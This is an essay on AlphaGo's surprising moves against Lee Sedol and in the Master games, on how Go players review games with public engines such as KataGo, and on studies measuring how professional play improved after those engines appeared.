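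People disagreed about how much the move had mattered. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* describes it as the apparent turning point. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead several times afterwards. In comments collected in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean 9-dan, blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made when short of time. Lee said he never felt he was leading. The commentators kept changing their minds about the score, while AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances rose steadily. In 2016 nobody had another engine strong enough to settle the question.

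By December 2019, KataGo would have played the same shoulder hit after making one other exchange, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). This is good evidence for the move, although KataGo learned in much the same way as AlphaGo and might share some of its errors. The match between the two engines also doesn't explain the reason for the move.

Silver said in 2020 that people now considered the move reasonable and that it had become part of Go knowledge. He didn't name any professional who had adopted it, so the time between people laughing at the move and professionals playing it could be anything up to four years.

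A less famous part of the same game, a fight on the lower side, puzzled people for longer. A viewer of Michael Redmond's video *AlphaGo to Zero* recalled that the Japanese professional Takao Shinji had judged the fight clearly good for White and could not see what AlphaGo was trying to do, and the viewer had agreed. Redmond, an American 9-dan who had commentated on the match, explained in the video how Black could squeeze White from the centre. The viewer thought this was the most convincing explanation so far, but still found it hard to see a group that White had cut off as a strength for Black.

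### Move 78

In the fourth game, on 13 March, AlphaGo played Black and built a large sphere of influence in the centre. Lee broke it up with a wedge at L11, a stone played between two enemy stones to create places to cut. AlphaGo answered at K10, Lee's stones escaped, and he won his only game of the match. Redmond called the move "really brilliant" that day. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

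On the day of the game, some amateurs already doubted that the wedge should have worked. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, apetresc (2016) asked what White could do if Black answered at L10 instead. He suspected that White's best result was a ko, a fight in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone and must make a threat elsewhere before each recapture. Black had more threats and would probably win it. In the same discussion, Solomon, a 5-dan amateur, argued that L10 was the stronger reply, though he thought the wedge was still Lee's best move.

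The professionals were slower to notice L10. An Younggil said that he had not seen it while watching the game. Gu Li and Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, both discussed the wedge in their live broadcasts, but Solomon found no mention of L10 in the passages he checked. Nearly four years later, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reported that KataGo kept a comfortable lead after the wedge.

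Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79 but that its evaluation did not fall until around move 87. A member of the forum suggested that the search had neglected the wedge because AlphaGo assigned such a low probability to Lee playing it, which fits how such engines allocate their playouts. Another member replied that AlphaGo had spent its usual minute or so on move 79, and argued that a longer search there would hardly have helped if the evaluation stayed wrong for eight more moves. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen count the episode among such engines' "delusions", which are specific to a particular network and do not appear every time.

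The first account of move 78 as a winning move was therefore probably wrong. Lee had found the move that was hardest to answer. Players could learn something about AlphaGo from this, but not a pattern to use in other games, and they had no reason to expect the same wedge again.

### Moves that threw points away

AlphaGo sometimes gave up points in the endgame for no visible gain. Some people found this silly and others suspicious. 361points mentions a theory that AlphaGo lost points on purpose to make its games look closer than they were. In May 2017, 361points traced the moves to AlphaGo's win-rate objective and raised the question of how an engine would play if its objective also gave a little weight to points, as KataGo's later did.

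The same explanation applies to handicap games between versions of AlphaGo. The version with extra stones began with a large lead and tended to play slackly, so a three-stone gap between two versions was worth less than three stones between humans. 361points counted it as two.

AlphaGo's preference for simple positions doesn't excuse every loss of points, because a wasted point may decide a close game. In one of the self-play games, White's 126th move certainly lost territory when the two sides had almost equal chances. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan called the move a mistake even though he knew of this preference.

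AlphaGo also lost points when it was behind. Near the end of the fourth game against Lee, it played several strange moves that apparently would help only if he answered them incorrectly. Losing by more points made no difference, since only the result counted.

The fifth game, on 15 March, was a harder case. AlphaGo was fighting to save a group of stones, and many live commentators had already found a line that put Lee in trouble. AlphaGo made a different exchange at move 58, and its group died. Redmond estimated that AlphaGo's error here lost about five points. When Fan studied the data for *Challenge Match*, he found that the win rate had barely changed. He called the choice foolish from a human point of view but saw some compensation. AlphaGo's move 60, which would have failed earlier, now worked because the dead stones could come back to life if Lee tried to refute it.

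A steady win rate is weak evidence that AlphaGo lost nothing in the exchange. In the fourth game, its evaluation had also stayed steady for eight moves after a losing mistake. Fan saw no such confusion in the fifth game, but he acknowledged that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to decide it. The dead stones were of some use later, but it remained unclear whether they were worth what AlphaGo gave up.

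### Hours of analysis for one move

Some surprises ended almost immediately. At move 40 of the fifth game, AlphaGo jumped towards the centre. Fan writes that nobody had imagined the move but everyone agreed with it once they saw it. He explains that White had four loosely placed groups, each with some limitation, and that the jump began to connect them, reduced Black's prospects at the top and started to enclose the centre.

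The same professionals were much worse at predicting AlphaGo's moves. A few moves later, Lee had an alternative that AlphaGo rated above the move he played. Nearly every commentary included a confident claim about White's sharpest answer to it, but AlphaGo's planned reply was a plain extension. Fan expected this to shock his readers, though he noted that AlphaGo might have chosen a different move had the position arisen.

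The commentators already had a method, *tewari* analysis, for checking whether a sequence was efficient. A player changes the order of the moves or removes equal numbers of black and white stones, then judges whether the remaining stones are well placed. Nie Weiping, a Chinese professional, removed four stones of each colour from the opening of the fifth game. Black's remaining stones were cramped, and too many of them did the same job. This supported AlphaGo's assessment that White was slightly ahead, with a 56 per cent chance of winning, even though Lee, playing Black, appeared to have gained a good deal of territory. Fan warned that the reduced position was not exactly equivalent to the real one.

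The method did not always give an answer. At move 20 of the third self-play game, White attached a stone to a black one in the corner, a move almost any professional would have rejected. Fan, Gu and Zhou used *tewari* on one continuation and found White clearly better, and other continuations also looked good for White. But there were too many variations for them to reach a definite conclusion about the move. Fan still predicted that it would appear in many games.

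White's 136th move in that game seemed to give points away. After several hours the three professionals decided that White needed the exchange, because without it Black would come out ahead in a later fight. Then Zhou noticed a threat that let Black capture three white stones anyway, so their explanation no longer worked. They looked repeatedly for a way to save the stones and found none. Finally they asked whether White was losing even if the stones died, and found that White could use the threats left around them to gain more in the centre.

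The analysts tested their first reason, gave it up and found a better one, which is stronger evidence of understanding than agreement with a finished sequence. Elsewhere in the commentary, Fan says that in Go there seems to be some way to make any move work. He meant this as praise of the game, but it is also a reason to be wary of explanations that take several hours to find.

They misjudged the overall balance too. By about move 83, Gu and Zhou thought the game "totally one-sided" in White's favour, but AlphaGo put White's chance of winning at 51.5 per cent. When Fan told them, they sighed and said that professionals often feel sure of a large advantage that disappears after a few soft moves. Fan explained the estimate: Black had a fair amount of territory, White's centre was not yet worth anything definite, and one of White's corners was not safe. White eventually won, but Black had the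 higher win rate for part of the game. The win rate also came from self-play, so it estimated the result if both sides continued as well as AlphaGo. Two people might find White's position much easier to play.

### Sixty online games

After the Seoul match, many professionals still did not accept that AlphaGo was stronger than the best humans. Lee said he did not feel it was necessarily better than him. According to 361points, the prevailing view was that Lee had started with false expectations and abandoned his usual style.

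That view lasted less than a year. Around New Year 2017, a new version of AlphaGo appeared on Asian Go servers under the name Master and won 60 fast games without a loss, mostly against top professionals. The players usually had about 30 seconds a move, but according to 361points, professionals estimate that fast play loses them only two to four points a game. Most of the games were effectively over within 50 moves, and the losers often couldn't say where they had gone wrong.

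Master crawled along the second line, built larger corner enclosures than professionals liked and played many shoulder hits. Its invasion at the 3-3 point in the opening caused the greatest stir.

### The early 3-3 invasion

White has a stone at D4 in the lower left corner, on the fourth line from each edge. Black invades at C3, diagonally beneath it. White blocks at D3, Black extends to C4, and White adds another stone to the wall. Professionals knew that Black could live in the corner this way, but they kept the invasion for later in the game.

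They objected to the position at the end of the sequence. Black continues with D2, under the white stones, and White blocks at E2. Black connects at C2 and White reinforces at F3. Black now has a small, secure corner, and White has a solid wall that, in the opening, faces a nearly empty board. Players traditionally valued White's influence more than Black's corner.

AlphaGo left out the last four moves of the old sequence. Baker and Fan explain that this makes Black's corner slightly less secure, but the stones can still escape up the left side, or Black can return to D2 and finish the sequence. Neither is urgent, because if White prevents one, Black can choose the other.

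This answers the objection because the omitted moves had helped White. Black had forced White to play E2 and F3, which closed the foot of the wall. If Black waits, the wall is less solid, and White has only what Baker and Fan call moderate influence. Black can also use the turn that would have gone to D2 to play elsewhere, for example in the open space that the wall faces. The players who rejected the old sequence had a good reason, but they were wrong to treat its last four moves as part of the invasion.

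Baker and Fan published this explanation on 10 April 2017, a little over three months after the Master games. By then at least one professional had tried the invasion in an official game, so players began adopting it no later than it was explained, and possibly earlier. The explanation shows why the new sequence is better for Black than the old one, but it doesn't prove that the corner is worth even a moderate wall, which is a judgement about the whole board. Master's 60 wins don't prove that either, since an engine so much stronger than its opponents could probably have won with an ordinary opening.

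The same is true of a second novelty from these months, in a complicated joseki called the Magic Sword. AlphaGo gave up its access to the outside in return for territory and left the opponent with a powerful wall. Most players would have refused the trade. Baker and Fan argue that the wall is worth less than it looks and may even become a target if its owner doesn't reinforce it. Kim Jiseok, a leading Korean professional, soon played the line in a tournament and won, but one win is little evidence that the opening is good or that he agreed with their reasoning.

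Baker and Fan also quote Zhou, who said that AlphaGo had made players feel freer and that everyone was now trying styles nobody had tried before. Professionals did not need to explain each move before they became willing to play differently.

### The last games

At the time of the Seoul match, Ke Jie said he would not lose to AlphaGo. In May 2017 he played it in Wuzhen with plenty of thinking time and lost all three games, so fast play could no longer explain human losses. After the second game, he said AlphaGo had seemed close to human the year before but now played "like the God of Go" (Fortune, 2017). A team of five Chinese professionals who discussed their moves also lost.

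DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition and published 50 games it had played against itself. Professionals had many more examples but could not try out alternatives on the program. In a two-hour video lecture, Fan went through many variations of just one game from a further set of self-play games. dhu163 translated the video for *alphago self-analysis by fan hui*.

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Silver recalls that during its 40 days of training without human games, it rediscovered human joseki and then replaced some with its own variations. By 2020, he said, professionals were studying these variations and top players had adopted them as the new norm. The rediscoveries suggest that much of the human tradition was sound. Silver doesn't explain why the replacements are better.

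At the end of 2017, DeepMind put a teaching tool online that gave AlphaGo's win rates for a fixed collection of openings. Players could look up a familiar sequence and compare the alternatives, but they could not enter a new position or get an explanation. Public engines soon let them enter new positions. In *8 years later* (2024), Lee judged that students could by then learn far more from games that AI had played.

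The reasons for playing the new Magic Sword and AlphaGo Zero's joseki remained the least settled, because professionals adopted both based on the engine's judgement. With the 3-3 invasion, players had a clear reason to prefer the new sequence to the old one, but the exact value of the wall was still a matter of opinion. The intervals below start from a move's first public appearance. Where nobody named the first professional game to use a move, the date given for professional use is the latest possible one.

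| Surprise | First reaction | First good explanation | First known professional use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | 10 March 2016: laughter and talk of a misplaced stone | Same day, in part | By 2020, within four years |
| Move 78, by Lee | 13 March 2016: praise as a brilliant winning move | Same day: Black had a better reply. KataGo kept Black's lead in 2020 | None, because it suited one position |
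| Slack endgame moves | 2016 to 2017: ridicule and suspicion | By May 2017, about 14 months after Seoul | None known; players cannot calculate win rates |
| Dead stones in game five | 15 March 2016: a clear mistake | September 2016, six months, still disputed | None known |
| Corner attachment at move 20 in self-play | September 2016: interest without a verdict | None by then | None known |
| Early 3-3 invasion | New Year 2017: a great stir | 10 April 2017, just over three months | By 10 April 2017 |
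| New Magic Sword | Early 2017: a trade most players would refuse | 10 April 2017, but it rests on judgement | By 10 April 2017, by Kim Jiseok |
| AlphaGo Zero's joseki | October 2017 onwards: professionals study them | None from Silver | By 2020, within three years |

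## How players question a public Go engine, from late 2017

Between October 2017 and February 2019, programmers released three free engines that let Go players try any move and see how the engine would punish it, as chess players had done at home since the 1990s.

### Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo

DeepMind had published AlphaGo Zero's design but kept the trained network private. On 25 October 2017 Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, released Leela Zero, a free program with the same design. Its network had not yet learned from self-play. Pascutto first estimated that his own hardware would need 1,700 years to reach AlphaGo Zero's level, according to SHINE's *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul*. From 10 November volunteers let him use their computers, and the first tool for automatic self-play followed on 15 November, according to Leela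 Zero's release notes.

Leela Zero has only a text-command interface, so players needed a graphical one. Lizzie, which reached version 0.3 in March 2018, draws the engine's output on the board. Each candidate move appears as a coloured circle containing its win rate and number of visits.

A British 4-dan amateur who posts as Uberdude described an evening of using Lizzie in a forum thread of that name, which Gomoto started in 2018. He opened AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol on a work laptop that ran about ten playouts a second. Move 37 was Leela Zero's third choice within a dozen visits. An older engine, Leela 0.11, had not considered the move in 360,000 simulations.

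After a few hundred more visits, the move was still a candidate but not the first choice. Another user found that Leela Zero favoured it less as the search went on. An amateur could now use an engine to assess in seconds a move that DeepMind's staff had debated for an hour or two.

Facebook released ELF OpenGo, its reproduction of AlphaGo Zero, with the trained network on 2 May 2018. Tian and Zitnick report in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (2018) that it beat Leela Zero, until then the strongest public engine, by 198 games to 2. It also won all 14 games against four Korean professionals from the world's top 30, including Shin Jin-seo. The professionals had unlimited time, and ELF took 50 seconds a move on one graphics card. ELF's network also ran inside Leela Zero's program, as Wu notes, so Lizzie users could switch to it.

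In February 2019 Facebook added a retrained network, a Windows program meant as a training aid, and an analysis of 87,000 professional games from three centuries (*FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights*, 2019).

David Wu released KataGo on 27 February 2019. It had passed ELF's strength after 19 days of training on at most 28 graphics cards, with about a fiftieth of ELF's computation. It won 239 of 400 games against ELF at 1,600 playouts a move. Players cared more that KataGo rated positions in points as well as win rates. Nate Morse told Lantz that this made it more useful for learning than any earlier engine, because people judge a game by counting.

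KataGo has no graphical interface either. Its documentation suggests several, including Lizzie and KaTrain, which bundles the engine so users have nothing else to install. Lizzie 0.7 added support for KataGo and a live estimate of territory.

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen saw the tools spread through a university course. In early 2019 the instructor demonstrated an analysis on one dedicated computer. A year later students routinely had most of their games analysed. In the second half of 2020 the server they played on began offering analysis immediately after a game.

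### What the score estimate and the ownership map mean

A win rate becomes uninformative once a game is one-sided. If Black has a 98 per cent chance of winning and makes a mistake that loses five points, the win rate may fall only to 96 per cent. A score estimate shows the mistake clearly because it drops from +20 to +15.

But "points" can mean two things, and KataGo at first showed the less helpful one, an estimate of the average margin if it played the game out against itself. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu worked through a case where this measure fails.

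Suppose a game is even until a player makes an endgame mistake that loses exactly 4 points. The player can now choose a calm move that loses by 4 for certain or a gamble that occasionally wins but loses by 20 on average. An engine that maximizes its chance of winning takes the gamble, so its self-play average is −20. The display would go from 0 to −20, and the player would conclude that the mistake lost 20 points.

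Wu proposed reporting the lead instead, which is the number of points one player would have to give the other to make the game fair. In his example the lead is −4. He made the change in version 1.3, in January 2020. The release notes in KataGo's *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)* give a second example. A free extra stone at the start should be worth about 14 points, twice the fair komi, because the player who would have needed 7 points of compensation now owes 7 instead. Older networks showed about 20, because the losing side would lose another 6 points on average by taking risks later.

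One flaw remained, as Wu warned. If the search already expects the gamble on the next move, the display still includes its cost.

KataGo also estimates who will own each intersection at the end of the game, on a scale from +1 (certain to be Black's) to −1 (certain to be White's). A value of +0.6 means roughly an 80 per cent chance for Black and 20 for White. Under Chinese rules every intersection counts for one point, so the sum of the values is Black's expected margin before komi.

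Wu added the ownership and score predictions to speed up training. A wrong ownership prediction shows which part of the board the network misjudged, which can't be read directly from a loss. In short test runs without these predictions, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) explains that KataGo doesn't use its ownership map to choose moves. The map can show a player where a move gains points, but not how KataGo arrived at the move. A user in the forum thread *Use KataGo for Scoring* had also seen the map and the score differ by 1.5 points in fairly normal positions.

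The map reveals more when players compare it before and after a change. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, automated such comparisons. Their program places a trial stone on a random empty intersection and records how far the average ownership shifts around each group and in each contested area. After many trials, it takes two areas, multiplies their shifts in each trial and averages the products. If the areas are unrelated, positive and negative products cancel out. A large average means that a move affecting one area tends to affect the other. A teacher might likewise tell a student that two groups depend on each other, but the program doesn't show why they do.

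### A review, move by move

A player reviewing a game usually starts with the graph of the lead and goes to the moves where it drops. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen advise doing this for won games too. Players tend to skip those, but when they do review them, they find that they made plenty of mistakes and won because the opponent made more.

Take the earlier example of the wall, with coordinates. White's four stones stand on M3 to M6 and face left, and they connect on the right to a safe white corner. Black has a stone at D4. Ana, playing Black, secured her corner with C6 and now returns to the position before that move. After 2,000 visits the engine's invented output looks like this:

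| Black's move | Visits | Win rate | Black's lead | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3, in front of the wall | 1,630 | 53% | +0.5 | 0 |
| K16, on the open upper side | 290 | 52% | +0.3 | 0.2 |
| C6, Ana's move | 80 | 43% | −1.1 | 1.6 |

The last column compares each move with the best one. KaTrain colours its candidates by this number and draws a small dot where the estimate is uncertain, according to its manual, PyPI's *Go/Baduk/Weiqi playing and teaching app with a variety of AIs*. Ana's move should have a small dot, because the search soon turned to more promising moves and its figure of 1.6 is based on only 80 visits.

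The principal variation after H3 shows White pressing from above and Black linking up with the corner. It is easy to agree with, but it doesn't show Ana what was wrong with C6. So she plays C6 on the board and lets the engine search from there. All 2,000 visits now go to White's replies. Black's lead settles at −1.9, which raises the loss from her move to 2.4 points, and White's best reply is H3, the point she had passed up.

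She still isn't convinced, because White's new area looks thin, so she invades it at K3. White blocks, her stone has no room to live between the wall and H3, and the lead drops to −5. Now she knows how White refutes her move and her first attempt to rescue it. If the engine's answer to K3 had surprised her, she could have played the answer she preferred and continued until nothing surprised her.

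The ownership map shows where the 2.4 points went. Ana compares the map after Black's H3 with the map after C6 and White's reply:

- In the corner, 12 intersections rise from an average of +0.60 to +0.80, a gain of 2.4 points.
- On the lower side, 20 intersections fall from +0.10 to −0.15, a loss of 5.0.
- The rest of the board adds 0.2.

So C6 made the corner safer, as she wanted, but it lost her twice as much on the lower side as she gained in the corner.

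### Testing a theory about the wall

Ana now has a theory that H3 is good because a wall is worth only as much as the open space in front of it. Morse described to Lantz how he checks such ideas. For example, he predicts that a move will raise his score by half a point, plays it, sees that it lowers it by 3 points instead, and tries to work out why. It is important to commit to the prediction before seeing the result.

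Ana changes the position in two ways and predicts the result each time. First she adds an uncapturable black group between H3 and the wall. The group takes up the space there, so H3 should no longer be better than C6. Then she restores the original position and cuts the wall off from White's safe corner by replacing the connecting stones with black ones. An isolated wall is weaker and will make less territory, so she expects H3 to matter less than it did in the game. She gives H3 and C6 the same number of visits in each position.

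| Position | Black's lead after H3 | Black's lead after C6 | Advantage of H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the game | +0.5 | −1.9 | 2.4 |
| Black already lives in front of the wall | +21.3 | +24.4 | −3.1 |
| The wall has lost its link to the corner | +8.0 | +0.6 | 7.4 |

The leads in the altered positions are large because she gave Black free stones. Both moves benefit from those stones, so only the last column is useful to her.

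She was right about the living group but badly wrong about the isolated wall, because H3 became three times as valuable. She looks at the ownership of White's four stones. It is about −0.95 in the game but −0.2 after H3 in the altered position, which means Black has a 40 per cent chance of capturing them. If Black plays C6 instead, White takes H3 and the stones are nearly safe again.

Ana had thought of the space only as future territory, but an isolated group also needs it to make eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group from being captured. Her revised theory is that Black should hurry to take the space in front of a wall that isn't yet alive, but that when the wall is safe, taking the space is one of several large moves. The original table fits this theory, because K16, on the far side of the board, was almost as good as H3.

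She made the revision after seeing the numbers, so they can't confirm it. The black stones she used to cut off the wall also strengthened Black nearby, which may account for part of the 7.4 points. A better test would be a new prediction about a position from another game, with a different wall.

### What the output leaves out

The engine showed Ana a better move, how much better it was, White's best replies and a map of where the points went. She supplied the ideas of territory and eyes herself. The output doesn't show that the wall needed room to live, or that the network values H3 for that reason. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen point out that human teachers are still useful here because they can explain why a move is good or bad.

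Ana's example was also easy to understand, because her invasion failed within a few moves in a way any strong amateur would recognise. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen find engine output most useful when a person could have thought of the idea but missed a key move later in the sequence. More often, they write, the engine's choice comes from better judgement of the whole board. A player who follows the principal variation to its end then reaches a quiet position with another evaluation, but no capture or failed invasion to explain the first one. Chess players had the same trouble with quiet positions, but Go has far more of them.

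Morse sees this as the main gap between people and engines. He told Lantz that a top professional can calculate two long variations accurately and still be unable to say which leaves him further ahead. KataGo can compare them, but its output is again a number.

Players disagree about how much it matters that the engine doesn't explain its moves. In *Are pros being underestimated?*, Fairbairn argues that strong professionals have always picked up new moves without being able to explain them, from the opening experiments of nineteenth-century Japan onwards. He thinks the engine's contribution is speed, since it confirms within minutes that a move is acceptable, which took earlier generations years of trial and error. Another forum member, gowan, replied to complaints about missing explanations that masters have often taught by telling pupils a move is wrong and leaving them to find out why.

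The comparison is only partly fair, because a master chooses which mistakes to mention to a particular pupil, while an engine gives every move a number. A third member, jlt, listed the questions he asks his engine after a game: what was the joseki move, could I have killed the group at move 124, how should I have defended at move 146, and what happens if Black cuts at move 157? He says this meets his need for explanations. The answer to each question is a move or a sequence of moves, which an engine can provide.

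### Shallow searches and tiny differences

The numbers look equally precise whether the search was deep or shallow. On Uberdude's laptop, Leela Zero kept following a ladder that didn't work. A ladder is a zigzag chase in which one side threatens to capture on every move, and the outcome may depend on a stone at the far end of the board. Each step is forced, but a search with few playouts may not reach the end. Wu avoided the problem in KataGo by using ordinary code to work out ladders and feeding the results to the network.

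The end of a principal variation is less reliable than its beginning. If 70 per cent of the playouts follow the favoured move at every turn, only about 28 out of 1,000 go through the tenth move. A player who wants to learn from that move should step forward to it and let the engine search again.

Longer searches help. When Egri-Nagy and Törmänen let engines run for millions of visits, the engines often found a better move long after the search seemed to have settled. But they also found that a very large search could become biased.

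A restarted search can recommend a different move, so restarting is a practical way to check whether a small difference is meaningful. In Ana's game, H3 was 0.2 points ahead of K16. If she restarted the search five times, C6 would trail every time, but K16 might lead twice, and then she would have no reason to call K16 a mistake.

Small differences add up. A professional who loses 0.1 points on each of 100 moves finishes 10 points behind without having made a notable error. Morse calls losses of this size common and more or less uncontrollable. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, one of them a professional player, think these small losses may be the main obstacle to learning from an engine. The human moves are good and the engine's are slightly better each time, for reasons spread across the whole board, so there may be no single lesson to learn.

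### When the engine is wrong

An engine's evaluation can be stable and still be wrong. In March 2020 Wu gave KataGo an option to avoid one joseki because the networks of the time might play it badly. Anyone who had memorised KataGo's moves there would have learned any errors too. An earlier version that year had a bug that could make it report a 100-point lead as 70 points. Researchers later found that KataGo misjudged certain encircling groups, a weakness that a person could exploit.

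KataGo also makes mistakes in complicated fights over whether a group lives. Morse says that an online community of Go programmers collects such positions, because more training on them makes KataGo stronger. He also recalls that Shin Jin-seo, commenting on his own world championship games for Korean television, would sometimes give KataGo's recommendation, call it an error and name a different move as correct. Even a claim from a player of Shin's level needs checking. One can play his move, have KataGo search deeply from there, and see whether its evaluation then matches his.

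Players can just as easily be too quick to conclude that the engine made a mistake. Morse was studying a game that KataGo had played against itself when he found a clever tactic about 50 moves after the position he was looking at, and he concluded that the losing side had missed it. The person who had run the game checked the engine's data and found that KataGo had predicted the tactic and played into it anyway, as the most complicated way to try to avoid a one-point loss.

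A second engine can help, but when the two disagree, it isn't always clear which is right. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen tried to produce perfectly balanced games by choosing an engine's best move at every turn. The games Leela Zero rated as balanced were far from even by KataGo's score, and Leela Zero didn't rate KataGo's balanced games as even either. They sided with KataGo because it reliably beat Leela Zero, which is good evidence that KataGo is stronger in general but weaker evidence that it is right about a particular position.

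### The answer sheet

Morse criticizes the players most sharply, and told Lantz that the most toxic way to see Go is as an answer sheet. He thinks people who look at the engine's move first never form their own question, and that weaker players have become far too confident that a move is right because it matches KataGo's choice. When he learned the game, he would suspect that a move had been bad, guess at a better one and try it next time.

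The interfaces let players work that way with an engine. In Lizzie, players can press a key to hide the engine's suggestions, and in KaTrain they can hide the next move of a recorded game and try to guess it. Morse says that professionals also practise by playing against KataGo, but that he knows less about how the very best of them study. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen mention top players who miss the sense of dialogue in such games, the feeling of two plans working against each other.

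dhu163, the amateur who translated Fan Hui's lecture, took guessing to an extreme. He went through a 262-move game that KataGo had played and wrote down up to five candidates before looking at each move. His first choice was right 154 times, and on 64 moves none of his candidates matched. The total flatters him somewhat, as he points out himself, because the openings are fairly fixed and a long ko fight made many moves obvious. He did worst in the transition from the opening to the middle of the game and again in the later endgame, where many small moves compete. The exercise took him hours, but it told him which parts of the game he couldn't yet predict.

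Knotwilg, another amateur in the same discussion, had made his clearest progress twenty years earlier by replaying his own games from memory on a wooden board, and he was thinking of going back to that. He wrote that constant supervision by an engine "inflates the impression of good review" while the player's own brain does less.

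## How fast professional Go changed: the measurements

Knotwilg worried that studying with an engine feels more useful than it is. Researchers can check this for professionals using game records. Tournament rules forbid players to consult an engine during a game, so if their moves are better than in 2015, the players themselves have improved.

### AlphaGo's moves or an engine's analysis

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, followed Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020, a period divided by two events. AlphaGo finished its match with Lee Sedol on 15 March 2016, which gave players its moves to study. Leela Zero came out on 25 October 2017, and players could then have any position analysed. During the 19 months in between, they could study a superhuman engine's moves but had little chance to use one to analyse positions of their own.

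The researchers had Leela Zero rate each move a professional made and the move it would have made instead:

$$\text{gap} = V(\text{engine's move}) - V(\text{player's move})$$

*V* is the player's win rate after the move. If the engine's choice leaves a player with a 52 per cent win rate and her own move leaves her with 49 per cent, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap over about 1.36 million moves was 3.52 percentage points. A minority of bad moves pulled the average well above the median, which was 1.68.

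The gap hardly changed after the Lee match. It fell clearly after Leela Zero's release, but only in each player's first 50 moves (roughly the first 100 of the game). From there to each player's 140th move, the curve for the Leela Zero years matches the curve from before AlphaGo.

The dates alone don't prove that the analysis caused the change, because players might have needed 19 months to learn from AlphaGo's games. So the researchers compared South Korean conscripts with players outside the army. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Conscripts play at most one tournament game a month, get short leave every other month and have no computer powerful enough for serious analysis. After Leela Zero's release, the gap was significantly smaller in most months for players outside the army, but only in April 2018 for conscripts.

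Conscripts went without study groups, practice partners and tournaments as well as the engine. But their gap did not widen, whereas lack of practice alone might be expected to widen it. A bigger problem is that averages from a few conscripts playing one game a month are very noisy and could easily hide a real improvement.

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned from the engine's "reasoning processes". That is a generous name for win rates and variations.

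### The first thirty moves of 25,033 games

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, looked beyond Korea. They took the first 30 moves of 25,033 games that 1,242 professionals played from 2015 to 2019, which makes 750,990 moves. Leela Zero needed about three months to rate them. Each player's score for a game is an average over his 15 moves:

$$\text{move quality} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{n=1}^{15}\left(p_n - p_n^{*}\right)$$

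Here *pₙ* is the win rate after the player's *n*th move and *pₙ\** is the win rate after the engine's choice. Suppose that in 15 moves a player plays the engine's choice ten times, loses 4 percentage points on each of four moves and loses 14 on the last. His total is −30 and his move quality is −2.0, about the average for the whole period.

The average was −2.47 before the first public engine and 0.756 higher afterwards, so the gap shrank by about 30 per cent. This estimate compares each player with his own earlier play and adjusts for his opponents.

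A revised version, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023), by Choi, Kang and colleagues, drops 60 games and also reports how quickly move quality improved. Before the engine's release, it had been rising by 0.007 percentage points a quarter. After the release, it rose by a further 0.116 points a quarter, and by the end of 2019 it was about 1.3 points above the old trend. The calculation fits a straight line to the years after the release, so a sudden jump would look like a gradual rise.

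Both versions use February 2017 as their starting date, when Gian-Carlo Pascutto added a neural network to Leela, the forerunner of Leela Zero. The researchers describe this Leela as the first public engine stronger than the best humans, but their own figures suggest that the date is too early.

Every professional could get an engine, so the researchers had no comparison group without access to one. They compared players who probably used engines more with players who probably used them less: players below the median age, about 27, with older ones, and Chinese and South Korean players with Japanese ones. On a scale of Google users' interest in AlphaGo where China scores 100, South Korea scored 97 and Japan 5. The table shows how much more the first group in each comparison improved since the first quarter of 2017, in percentage points per move.

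| Period | Younger over older players | China and South Korea over Japan |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2017 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| July to September 2017 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| October to December 2017 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| January to March 2018 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| April to June 2018 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| July to September 2018 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| October to December 2018 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 2019 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 0.05, so a single low quarter means little. But the younger players' average lead more than doubled, from 0.12 in the last three quarters of 2017 to 0.29 in 2018, and the average lead of the Chinese and South Korean players more than tripled. The jump came in the first quarter of 2018, two to five months after Leela Zero appeared. This fits the Korean study, which found little improvement before October 2017.

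Compared with players aged thirty and over, those in their twenties improved by 0.20 percentage points more, and teenagers by 0.30 more. Teenagers' usual improvement with age is an unlikely explanation, because the gap between younger and older players had not been widening before 2017. Choi and colleagues think younger players were more willing and better able to use the new tool.

The younger players' lead faded gradually after the opening. It averaged 0.209 over the first 30 moves, 0.183 over the first 60, 0.156 over the first 120 and 0.053 over the first 180, where it was no longer statistically significant. Every range includes the opening, which raises the later averages. Subtracting the earlier moves leaves a lead of roughly 0.16 for moves 31 to 60 and 0.12 for moves 91 to 120, but almost nothing for moves 121 to 150.

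The researchers offer two reasons. People find it hardest to judge a nearly empty board, so they can learn the most from an engine there. Openings also repeat. A professional who plays 100 practice games against an engine will meet similar first moves 100 times, but any particular middle game only once.

### Fewer blunders or many small gains

Shin Jin-seo, then the world's top-ranked player, said in a 2021 interview that discussing a finished game with colleagues had become almost meaningless, because the engine shows how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning. He called a fall in the win rate from 60 to 40 per cent an error, and a fall from 80 to 20 a critical mistake.

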